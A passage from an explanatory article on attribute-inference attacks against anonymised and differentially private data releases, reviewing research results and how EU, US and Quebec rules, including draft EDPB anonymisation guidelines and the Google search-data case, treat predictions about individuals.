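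De Finetti's theorem justifies treating the smoking rates as unknown. If the order of the records carries no information, they behave as if the rates had been picked at random and each record then drawn independently. Every record is then evidence about the rates, and so about every other person. Earlier work often assumed that all arrangements consistent with the release are equally likely, which prevents the attacker from learning anything. In Kifer's example, a table has 100 non-smokers without lung cancer, 99 smokers with it, and one more smoker whose diagnosis is missing. Under the older assumption, that smoker has a 50 percent chance of cancer, while Kifer's method gives 100/101, or about 99 percent.

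Kifer tested the attack on 30,162 records from Adult, the census extract that Golob and colleagues also used. The hidden attribute was occupation, which had 14 possible values.

| People per group | Counting within the group | Kifer's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 77% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% |
| 4 | 25% | 41% |

Larger groups helped, but some people stayed exposed. With four people per group, the attack gave one occupation a probability of at least 80 percent for about 11 percent of the targets, and about 67 percent of those predictions were correct. The attack was overconfident, as naive Bayes often is, but far more accurate than counting.

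Anatomy makes the attack easier by leaving the known attributes exact. Kifer expects coarsened tables to be vulnerable too, but only sketches how. Suppose three people aged 16 to 45 form a group, one of them has heart disease, and the target is 45. If the groups of older people have more heart disease, the attacker can infer that the target is the most likely of the three to have it. Wong, Fu and colleagues (2011) call such patterns "foreground knowledge" because the attacker learns them from the release itself.

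### How much of this is general knowledge?

Clifton and Tassa doubted that Kifer's method was an attack on privacy. They knew of no comparison between its success on people in the table and its success on held-out people. Boreale, Corradi and Viscardi (2020), in *Relative Privacy Threats and Learning From Anonymized Data*, designed a measure to address this objection. They calculate what a reader of the release would conclude about anyone with the target's known attributes, and what an attacker who also knows that the target is in the table would conclude. They count only the difference between the two as a threat.

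The comparison is easy to make for Kifer's hospital. Suppose another non-smoker comes from the same population but has no record in the table. The same assumptions about smoking rates give these probabilities:

| Condition | Target in group 6 | Non-smoker outside the table |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 16% | 15% |
| Flu | 0% | 32% |
| None | 84% | 53% |

The 16 percent chance of cancer comes almost entirely from general knowledge about non-smokers. The target's presence in group 6 rules out flu, which raises the probability that she has no condition from 53 to 84 percent.

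Kifer's experiment did not include held-out people, but other results on the Adult data suggest that the attack would have done much worse on them. Brickell and Shmatikov trained a decision tree to predict occupation from the unaltered columns, and it was correct for about 32 percent of the records it had not seen. Kifer's attack on groups of two used fewer columns and was correct 77 percent of the time. Most of that difference probably comes from the release narrowing each person's occupation to two possibilities.

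### Undoing the coarsening

A cautious publisher might treat every column as something an attacker could know, and coarsen them all. No separate hidden column then remains, so ℓ-diversity and t-closeness add nothing to k-anonymity. In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022), Aloni Cohen proved that an attacker can partly reverse even this protection if the software coarsens values in fixed steps and never more than it has to. Suppose two otherwise identical records form a group and both show the age as "20 to 39". If both people were in their twenties, or both in their thirties, the software would have printed the narrower range, so one must be in their twenties and the other in their thirties.

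Cohen did not test the method on existing software, and he knows of no package that is guaranteed to coarsen data as little as possible. He also attacked a k-anonymous dataset that Harvard and MIT had published from EdX, their online learning platform. He re-identified three students using LinkedIn profiles and showed that thousands more could be vulnerable.

### What grouping costs researchers

To test whether grouped tables are worth publishing, Brickell and Shmatikov compared them with a crude alternative in which the publisher leaves out either the known attributes or the hidden one. An attacker who has only the known attributes then learns nothing about any particular person.

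In one test on the Adult data, the attacker knew each target's age, sex and race and guessed the most common occupation in the target's group.

| Release | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Known attributes left out | 13.3% |
| k-anonymity, k = 1,000 | 22.2% |
| ℓ-diversity, ℓ = 5 | 22.7% |
| ℓ-diversity, ℓ = 10 | 17.3% |
| t-closeness, t = 0.3 | 21.9% |
| t-closeness, t = 0.2 | 17.3% |
| Unaltered table | 23.7% |

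Putting people in groups of at least a thousand lowered the attacker's accuracy by only 1.5 points. Brickell and Shmatikov conclude that k-anonymity did not improve privacy on this data. But one person's record hardly affects the most common occupation among a thousand people, so nearly all of the attacker's gain must come from general links between age, sex, race and occupation. Under a test on held-out people, that gain would not count as a leak.

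Brickell and Shmatikov then measured usefulness by how accurately a researcher could predict marital status, which was neither a known nor a hidden attribute. The researcher was right 69.5 percent of the time with the full table and 69.3 percent without the occupation column. Publishing occupation therefore added almost nothing, and all the grouped tables gave less accurate predictions than leaving it out. Across their experiments, even modest gains in privacy destroyed nearly all the usefulness that grouping was meant to preserve.

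This harsh result comes from one dataset with few columns. It also depends on the researcher's question, because someone who studies how occupation differs by race needs both columns. In *Protecting Biomedical Data Against Attribute Disclosure* (2019), Spengler and Prasser cite a criticism by Li and Li that the method is unsound, and Spengler and Prasser's own results are less bleak. They used 1,193,645 records from a US health survey and 68,725 census responses from Massachusetts. The attacker knew sex, age and race, and tried to predict marital status or education with logistic regression. All the tables were 5-anonymous, and some also met ℓ-diversity, t-closeness or a similar rule called β-likeness. Spengler and Prasser checked whether each rule gave a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than publishing the column the attacker tried to predict unchanged or deleting it.

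None of the rules reduced the risk for marital status without at least a proportional loss of detail. For education, which has 25 or 26 more evenly spread values, several settings reduced the risk considerably with little loss of detail. Simple ℓ-diversity, which only counts distinct values, often did better than the newer rules. Spengler and Prasser suggest trying values of ℓ up to 5.

Their measures of usefulness and risk are both rough. They judged usefulness by how much detail the values kept, without using the data for any research. They tested for risk with logistic regression, which was a weak attack in the benchmark by Golob and colleagues and may have missed some of the risk.

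### Why the conflict is hard to avoid

A researcher and an attacker who want to predict income from age, sex and occupation both train a classifier on those columns. Brickell and Shmatikov point out that usefulness and disclosure are the same quantity when the researcher's target is the hidden attribute and all the predictors are known attributes. Under t-closeness with t set to zero, every group has the same mix of hidden values, so the known attributes no longer help anyone predict the hidden one.

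A release can in principle resist prediction and remain useful, because a useful pattern can depend on the known and hidden attributes together. Suppose men and women are equally likely to carry a gene, and a drug works only for men who carry it and women who don't. An attacker who knows only a person's sex learns nothing about whether they carry the gene, but a researcher can still discover whom the drug helps. An attacker who also knew whether the drug had worked for that person could infer the gene. Brickell and Shmatikov built an artificial table of this kind from coin flips, and it was both perfectly private and perfectly useful. They doubt that real data often behaves this way.

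### Differential privacy as a limit on the odds

Differential privacy limits one record's influence on a release without requiring the publisher to guess which attributes an attacker knows. Suppose two versions of the original table differ only in Carla's income. The publisher's method adds random noise, so both versions could lead to the same release. For every possible release, the probability of getting it from one version must be at most e^ε times the probability of getting it from the other.

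The limit applies directly to an attacker's beliefs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a value after seeing the release are the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities. So:

odds after ≤ e^ε × odds before

Suppose an attacker believes a person has a 10 percent chance of having a diagnosis, or odds of 1 to 9. With an epsilon of 1, the odds can rise by a factor of at most 2.72, to 0.30, or a probability of 23 percent. With an epsilon of 10, the maximum factor is about 22,000, and the probability can exceed 99.9 percent.

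| Epsilon | Highest probability, starting from 10% | Highest probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 23% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 69% | 17% |
| 5 | 94% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.96% | 99.6% |

Some versions of the definition compare tables with and without a person's record. Changing a value then counts as removing one record and adding another, so the factor is e^(2ε). With an epsilon of 1, the 10 percent could rise to 45 percent. A publisher who states an epsilon should therefore also state which definition it uses.

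These are worst cases, but some methods reach them. Golob and colleagues mention randomised response, which records each person's yes-or-no answer correctly with a fixed probability and flips it otherwise. If 90 percent of answers are correct, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is an epsilon of only about 2.2. The 2020 US census used an epsilon of about 19.6, and at that level the formal limit rules out almost nothing. Clifton and Tassa point out that k has a plain meaning whatever the data, whereas there is no clear way to set a general policy for epsilon.

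### What other people's records reveal

The starting odds in this calculation already include whatever can be learned from everyone else's records, so an attacker who doesn't have those records can learn a great deal from the release without exceeding the limit.

In *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010), an early version of the paper that Jayaraman and Evans cite, Cormode demonstrated this with naive Bayes, which uses only counts. With m known attributes, each person affects at most m of these counts, so the noise can be small. At an epsilon between 0.1 and 1, the noise was usually between a few people and a few dozen, which is enough to hide one person but hardly changes a count in the thousands.

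Cormode's attack on the Adult data ran in about three seconds. Its accuracy fell only gradually as he added noise, and it was still useful to an attacker at an epsilon of 0.01. It was about as accurate for held-out people as for those in the data, so being in the data added little to a person's risk from this attack, as differential privacy guarantees. The classifier gave one marital status a probability above 80 percent for about a quarter of the records, and predictions this confident were up to 85 percent correct in some of his tests. Cormode also found that, measured on the same scale, this attack and attacks on ℓ-diverse tables could be quite similar in accuracy.

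He still calls this a privacy risk because an attacker who would never pay for a large genetic study costing millions can build a classifier for free from its published statistics.

The limit is also weaker for people whose records are correlated. If four relatives share a hidden value, changing it changes four records, so the factor becomes e^(4ε). With an epsilon of 1, the 10 percent could rise to 86 percent.

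### Protection levels off near an epsilon of 10

The formal limit keeps loosening as epsilon grows, but attackers' measured success does not keep rising with it. Golob and colleagues made synthetic tables with six differentially private methods at nine settings of epsilon, from 0.1 to 1,000, and attacked them with a random forest, naive Bayes and CoBP-RA. On the Adult data, raising epsilon from 0.1 to 10 increased the average score by between 5.7 and 11.4 points, depending on the method. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −0.9 and +3.4 points, and for three of the six methods the change was too small to distinguish from zero. Against MST, where always guessing the most common value scored about 10, the random forest's scores were:

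| Epsilon | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 16.0 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 25.4 |

Golob and colleagues explain the levelling off by what the methods can represent. Most of the methods first measure counts for small sets of columns, such as age with occupation, add noise to them, and then build records that match the noisy counts. At an epsilon of 10, the noise is already small compared with the counts, so a larger epsilon makes them only slightly more exact and adds few new relationships between columns. All six methods levelled off, although they build their records in very different ways, including graphical models and an evolutionary search. Earlier work found that membership inference keeps improving up to an epsilon of 1,000 on two of these methods. Membership inference needs only one yes-or-no answer per person, so tiny traces of a record can be enough,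 while attribute inference needs relationships between several columns.

The plateau was observed with these methods but is not guaranteed. Golob and colleagues did not test neural networks or language models trained with differential privacy, which learn directly from the records and might keep revealing more as epsilon grows.

The memorisation gap was small for all six methods, between −0.1 and 2.1 points, and no larger at an epsilon of 1,000 than at 1. So lowering epsilon from 10 to 0.1 probably protects people mainly by blurring general patterns, which researchers also lose, rather than by preventing the copying of individual records. On the all-numeric California housing data, models trained on tables from MST or AIM with an epsilon of 1 or less predicted house prices worse than guessing the average. At an epsilon of 10, the tables recovered about half of the real data's usefulness.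 Golob and colleagues conclude that for such data no setting gives both privacy and usefulness.

### How closely risk follows usefulness

Golob and colleagues also compared usefulness and risk across nine releases made with different methods. They measured usefulness by training a classifier on each release to predict income and testing it on real people. The rank correlation between usefulness and the random forest's success was 0.63, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.07). With only nine releases, this evidence is suggestive at best.

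A publisher can sometimes reduce risk by changing the method without losing the kind of accuracy it cares about. TVAE and MST at an epsilon of 0.1 reproduced the distributions of single columns almost equally well, but the random forest scored about 50% higher on TVAE's table. PrivBayes, another of the six private methods, matched those distributions about as well as a second sample of real people would. Attackers still did worse on its table than on those of three neural generators that matched the distributions much less well. The publisher has to attack the table to find out whether a change of method helps, because no measure of similarity to the real data reliably predicted the risk.

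### Coarser values, samples and restricted access

Statistical offices have long coarsened geography by requiring a minimum population in every area they name. Clifton and Tassa cite thresholds of 10,000 and 100,000 people. Coarser areas make it harder to find a particular person's row, but they do little to prevent predictions based on general patterns, as the attack on groups of a thousand suggests. Coarsening can also fail to protect someone who is unlike the rest of their group. In one of Clifton and Tassa's examples, a publisher puts a five-year-old into a group aged 5 to 15 in which everyone else is a teenager. If all but one of the group's diseases usually occur only in teenagers, the remaining one probably belongs to the child.

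Clifton and Tassa list sampling as a standard method but don't measure what it achieves. If a publisher releases a random 1 percent of its records, 99 out of 100 possible targets have no record in the release. An attacker who doesn't know who is in the sample can't be sure that a matching row belongs to the target. Sampling hardly weakens prediction from general patterns, because 1 percent of a large country's population is still millions of rows, and Cormode needed only about 30,000. It also doesn't protect people whom an attacker knows to be in the sample.

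Restricted access is the only one of these measures that can keep general patterns from an attacker without removing them from the data. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, accept only de-identified records into their database of genotypes and phenotypes, and still require researchers to get approval before using them. According to Clifton and Tassa, US health organisations have made little use of the legal option of removing a fixed list of details, and instead share data under agreements that limit what recipients may do. The drawbacks they see are that the shared data can be more identifiable than a public release would be, and that every new use needs a new agreement, even if it adds no risk. They give no figures on how often recipients break such agreements, so it is hard to compare the protection agreements provide with that of an altered table.

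A publisher can also keep the records and only answer questions about them, adding differentially private noise to each answer. The epsilons of the answers add up, so two answers with an epsilon of 0.5 each use 1 from a fixed total budget. Clifton and Tassa warn that the public could quickly use up the budget of an open system. Giving each user a separate budget works only if the publisher can check who the users are and prevent them from pooling their answers.

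## When does the law count a predictable release as anonymous?

In the European Union, whether a publisher needs such agreements depends first on whether the table still contains personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. Anyone who holds personal data needs a legal basis for using it and must tell people what happens to it. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so it does not stop anyone from copying it, selling it or training a model on it. The publisher still needs a legal basis for making the anonymous table, because doing so involves processing personal records.

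Under the GDPR, data is personal if somebody could identify the person it describes by means "reasonably likely to be used". The definition does not mention prediction, so regulators have had to work out whether a good guess about someone's income or diagnosis makes a table personal data.

### The 2014 criterion

The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body on data protection that the EU has since replaced, gave an early answer in its *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). The opinion named three risks: singling out a person's records, linking records about the same person, and inference. It defined inference as the possibility of deducing an attribute's value from other attributes "with significant probability".

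This definition covers the standard classifier attack. It also covers an attacker who guesses that construction workers are men, because it takes no account of where the attacker's knowledge comes from. Elsewhere the opinion sets a stricter standard, under which effective anonymisation should prevent everyone from "inferring any information" in the dataset. One of its examples is a table of five people whose incomes the publisher has shuffled. A reader can easily undo the shuffling, since the chief executive presumably earns the 100,000 and the unemployed man the 5,000. The reader relies mostly on general knowledge about jobs, although the exact figures come from the release.

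In the draft paper *Testing the robustness of anonymization techniques*, Acs, Castelluccia and Le Métayer argue that only useless datasets could meet a broad reading of the inference criterion, because people use data precisely to infer new things. To make the criterion workable, regulators would have to limit it to inferences about "specific" people with "sufficient" accuracy, and someone would have to decide where those limits lie. A rule that links smoking to lung cancer should clearly be acceptable. An inference about the inhabitants of one building may or may not be, depending on how many people live there.

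El Emam and Álvarez (2015) had already criticised the opinion in *A critical appraisal of the Article 29 Working Party Opinion 05/2014*. According to Acs and colleagues, they think publishers should concentrate on preventing re-identification, and an ethics council should deal with inferences that could be used in a discriminatory or stigmatising way. Acs and colleagues think inference should be the main concern, because records in a well-anonymised table are noisy or aggregated, so an attacker gains little by matching a name to a row.

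The test by Acs and colleagues compares predictions of a person's sensitive value from the release with predictions from a version made without that person's record. The release passes if the two sets of predictions are similar. Acs and colleagues also wanted a committee to review releases that pass, because inferences about whole groups can still do harm.

### Specific and meaningful inferences

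A similar test now appears in draft guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the successor to the Working Party. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted for public comment on 7 July 2026, keep three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. A release fails the third only if someone can draw an inference from it that is both specific and meaningful.

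An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful as well, it must rely on the release, be impossible to obtain from general knowledge or data about the population at large, and yield information whose use is liable to affect the person's rights and interests.

The board prefers testers to trace how the attacker reached the conclusion. That may be impossible with an opaque model, so testers can instead compare the release with a second version made without John Smith's data. If an inference about him works equally well with both versions, it comes from data about people who resemble him, and the release passes the test for him. If the publisher has deleted the original data and can't make a second version, it can try to show that general knowledge would have supported the same conclusion.

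The comparison applies the held-out test from the research literature to one person at a time. Synthetic data generators are random, so a careful tester would need many tables of each kind to separate the effect of John Smith's record from chance. The comparison can also miss the problem that exposed Bob. Suppose five people in a group all have cancer, and the publisher's rule requires groups of at least four. Without one of them, the release still shows four patients who all have cancer, so a neighbour who believes the fifth is in the table would draw the same conclusion from either version. Tracing the inference would show that it rests on a handful of people rather than on the population at large. The board recognises this type of inference, and gives the example of a table of diagnoses by sex, birth year and shortened postcode, from which someone who knows that a person is included can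 infer that person's diagnosis.

### The loan applicant

The board gives the example of a bank making a harmless inference from an anonymised table of past loans. The table shows that people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. A new applicant, whose record was never in the table, has that combination, so the bank infers that the applicant is a high risk. The inference is specific because it concerns one identified person, but it is not meaningful in the board's sense, so the table could still count as anonymous.

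A former borrower who applies again would be a harder case, because their record is in the table. If hundreds of others share the same combination of attributes, the bank would reach the same conclusion without that record. If nobody else does, the bank is drawing its conclusion from the applicant's own history, and the table does not count as anonymous.

The bank's conclusion about the new applicant is personal data even though the table is not, so the bank must comply with the GDPR when it scores the applicant. For people outside the data, such as the smoker whose premium rises because of a study of other smokers, EU law thus works mainly through rules on use, as Francis and Wagner's position would suggest. The Working Party warned in 2014 that decisions based on properly anonymised data can affect people's private lives.

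### When a release fails

A release that meets all three criteria may count as anonymous. A release that fails one is not automatically personal data, but the publisher has to look further, mainly at who could carry out the attack. In one of the board's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that five of the six engineers form a team that earns €480,000 in total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. If the report stays internal, the published total fails only for people who can see the report.

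A publisher can skip this analysis by assuming that everyone has access to every means of attack. The board calls this the simplified approach. It is easier and safer, but it may lead the publisher to treat an anonymous table as personal data.

d'Entremont and colleagues find the draft unclear about how a release that fails on inference could still be anonymous. A publisher can excuse an isolated record by showing that nobody could connect it to a person. But an inference counts only if it already concerns an identifiable person, which seems to leave little to examine except who is able to make it.

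### Anonymous for whom

The emphasis on who holds the data comes from *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had passed comments from shareholders and creditors to an outside firm with codes in place of names. The court held that the same information can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. It also held that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors about the firm, because their comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them.

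Under the stricter 2014 opinion, if an organisation kept its original records, an altered extract with one row per event remained personal data for everyone who received it. Under the new draft, a hospital can give an independent institute a table that is anonymous for the institute, while the hospital must still treat it as personal data. A firm that analyses the table on the hospital's behalf must also treat it as personal data, because the hospital's perspective applies to both. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, calls this striking because the SRB case itself concerned data sent to such a firm.

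The distinction between holders matters much less for a public file, because everyone is a possible holder. In an earlier case about a press release, the court considered that its readers would include investigative journalists, who have better research skills than most people. The board's list of people who might identify someone also includes neighbours, colleagues, unethical companies and criminals. In one example, a research institute keeps a table of diagnoses under strong security and concludes that nobody who knows which patients took part is likely to obtain it. That conclusion would no longer hold if the institute put the table on its website, because a neighbour like Alice could download it.

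### A draft and a proposed change to the law

Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. d'Entremont and colleagues published their appraisal in November but worked from the July text. They note that some responses had pointed out inconsistencies, so a later version could differ on points that matter here. The law firm Sidley expects most of the text to survive, as has usually happened with the board's earlier drafts (*EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

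The law behind the guidelines may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to Millendorf, a lawyer at Foley & Lardner, it would add three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data. White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that, under the change, data would not necessarily be personal even if someone could use it to identify a person. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected, and the supervisor said the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

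The national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, sided with the regulators. Their position, announced on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the present definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that it would add wording on when someone is identifiable. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position. Its members have tabled more than a thousand amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the privacy campaign group noyb. The dispute is mostly about whose ability to identify people should matter. Neither version would directly settle when a prediction counts as a leak, although new wording on identifiability could affect it.

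### Identity in the United States, inference in Quebec

US health privacy rules centre on identity. A hospital can meet them by removing 18 listed kinds of detail, as long as it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone, or by having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. Neither route requires a test of what a reader could predict from the data.

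Bob's row would pass under the first route. The rules allow exact ages up to 89, and they allow the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. A hospital could therefore publish a row with Bob's age, the digits 130 and the word "cancer". If all the 31-year-old men in that area's records had cancer, Alice would learn Bob's diagnosis without knowing which row was his.

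D'Entremont and colleagues point out that Quebec's regulation on anonymisation explicitly requires organisations to consider the risk of inference, as well as the risks of isolating a person and of connecting datasets.

### No number in the law

None of these rules sets a precision, a coverage or an epsilon that a release must meet. The US expert needs to find a "very small" risk, the Working Party wrote of "significant probability", and the EDPB looks for enough confidence "in the circumstances at hand" to treat a person differently. The draft does, however, come closer to some research measures than to others:

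| Question | EDPB's draft | Researchers' measures |
|---|---|---|
| How sure must the attacker be? | Sure enough to treat the person differently | Precision above a confidence threshold |
| How many people must the attack expose? | One is enough | Coverage, or an average over everyone |
| What could anyone have predicted anyway? | Whatever a version without the person's record would support | Success on held-out people, or the best model on the original data |
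| Does the attribute have to matter? | Yes, it must be liable to affect the person's rights and interests | The tester chooses the hidden attribute |

The largest conflict is over how many people must be protected. The board considers a dataset anonymous only if everyone in it is protected, so an attack that works against even one person counts as successful. The table that reveals three diagnoses among 30,000 people would therefore not be anonymous, but a publisher relying on Francis and Wagner's first filter could release it, because its anonymity loss coefficient is far below 0.5.

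The attacker also has to know which guesses to trust. In another of the board's examples, someone uses a large organisation's staff data to infer salaries and gets one employee's right, but can't tell which one. The board does not count this as a failure of anonymisation. That is a reason to prefer measures that rank guesses by confidence, as Francis and Wagner's does, over measures that make the attacker guess about everyone.

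The draft's main test uses an anonymised version without the person's record as its baseline, so it is closer to the held-out comparison than to Francis's best model on the original data. But an inference also doesn't count if someone could obtain it from data about the population at large. A publisher might argue that Francis's model shows which inferences meet that condition, even though it learns from confidential records. The draft does not clearly settle whether this argument holds, and the answer could change whether a release counts as anonymous when the two baselines give different results.

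The board describes the size of the difference only by saying that the release should lead to a significantly different belief about the person, one "on which an action could turn". A rise from 1 to 35 percent in a patient's probability of a rare diagnosis could therefore count as significant under the draft, though the expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues might accept it. Differential privacy uses the same comparison, but no regulator has said which epsilon is low enough. d'Entremont and colleagues find the board unclear even on whether a formal maximum risk is always necessary.

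### The Google search data

The first large test of these ideas is the EU Digital Markets Act's requirement that Alphabet, Google's parent company, share search data with competitors. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified that Alphabet must remove user and device identifiers and keep the day, but not the time, of each search. It must drop any query containing a name or other item that no more than 50 signed-in users searched for over 13 months. It must also replace locations with regions, and each combination of region, language and device must cover at least 1,000 signed-in users a day. It may keep at most three related queries together. Recipients must keep the data in a separate environment, may not link it to other data, and must submit to audits.

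The Commission considers the remaining risk too high if an attacker could find a chosen person's searches, name the person behind a random search, or name many users with fairly simple methods. All three tests concern matching searches to people, which is why they leave the gap on inference that d'Entremont and colleagues noted. The rule of 50 users removes rare searches, but people with common characteristics can still be easy to predict.

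An outsider could hardly fill this gap. A search for diabetes may concern the user, the user's child or something the user has just read, so the tester often has no true answer to check an inference against. Comparing results with and without a person's data requires the original searches and the anonymisation software, which only Alphabet has.

The trial by d'Entremont and colleagues therefore measured only re-identification. Their 98,501 targets lived in six countries, and many had attended conferences or sports events. The team built a profile of each target from public sources and looked for matching searches, and Google's staff checked the suspected matches. The team correctly matched about 93 people, or 0.094 percent of the targets. Each verified match took three hours of work on average, or about €105, not counting Google's checks or the Gemini AI model. At that rate, the whole exercise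 cost roughly €10,000.

They set the threshold at 0.47 percent by starting from the strictest limits in existing standards and adjusting for errors in the data, the recipients' safeguards and five teams attacking independently. The estimated risk stayed below the threshold in every country but not in every region, and it exceeded the threshold under some stricter assumptions, such as treating all uncertain matches as correct. The threshold also limits only the average risk, whereas the board requires an insignificant risk for every individual.

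Alphabet had tested an earlier version of the measures, using 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts over at least two months, and reported identifying several people in under two hours. The Commission disputed how realistic the test was, but tightened several measures.

The recipients will have to comply with the GDPR in any case. The measures protect only the people who search, so the Commission accepts that the shared data will still contain personal data about the people they search for.

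### The likelihood of a real attack

d'Entremont and colleagues consider €105 per match too cheap to deter an attacker. Attribute inference can cost far less per person, as Cormode's three-second attack on census records suggests. The EDPB likewise considers that time and cost would rarely stop the known techniques, and expects AI agents to make them cheaper still. It also warns publishers not to rely on an attacker's lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and can change.

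Risk analysts often estimate risk by multiplying the probability that someone attacks by the probability that the attack succeeds. Audits, contracts and secure environments make an attack less likely. A publisher of an open file has no such controls, so it has to rely on changes to the data for protection.

We have little evidence for estimating the probability of an attack on an open file. The best-known cases involve journalists and researchers who re-identified people. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of their names, and journalists traced one woman from her searches. Francis and Wagner knew of no reported malicious attack on anonymised data, but attribute inference would rarely leave a trace. An insurer could train a model on an open health file and use it to raise a customer's premium, and the customer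 could not tell that the file had been used.
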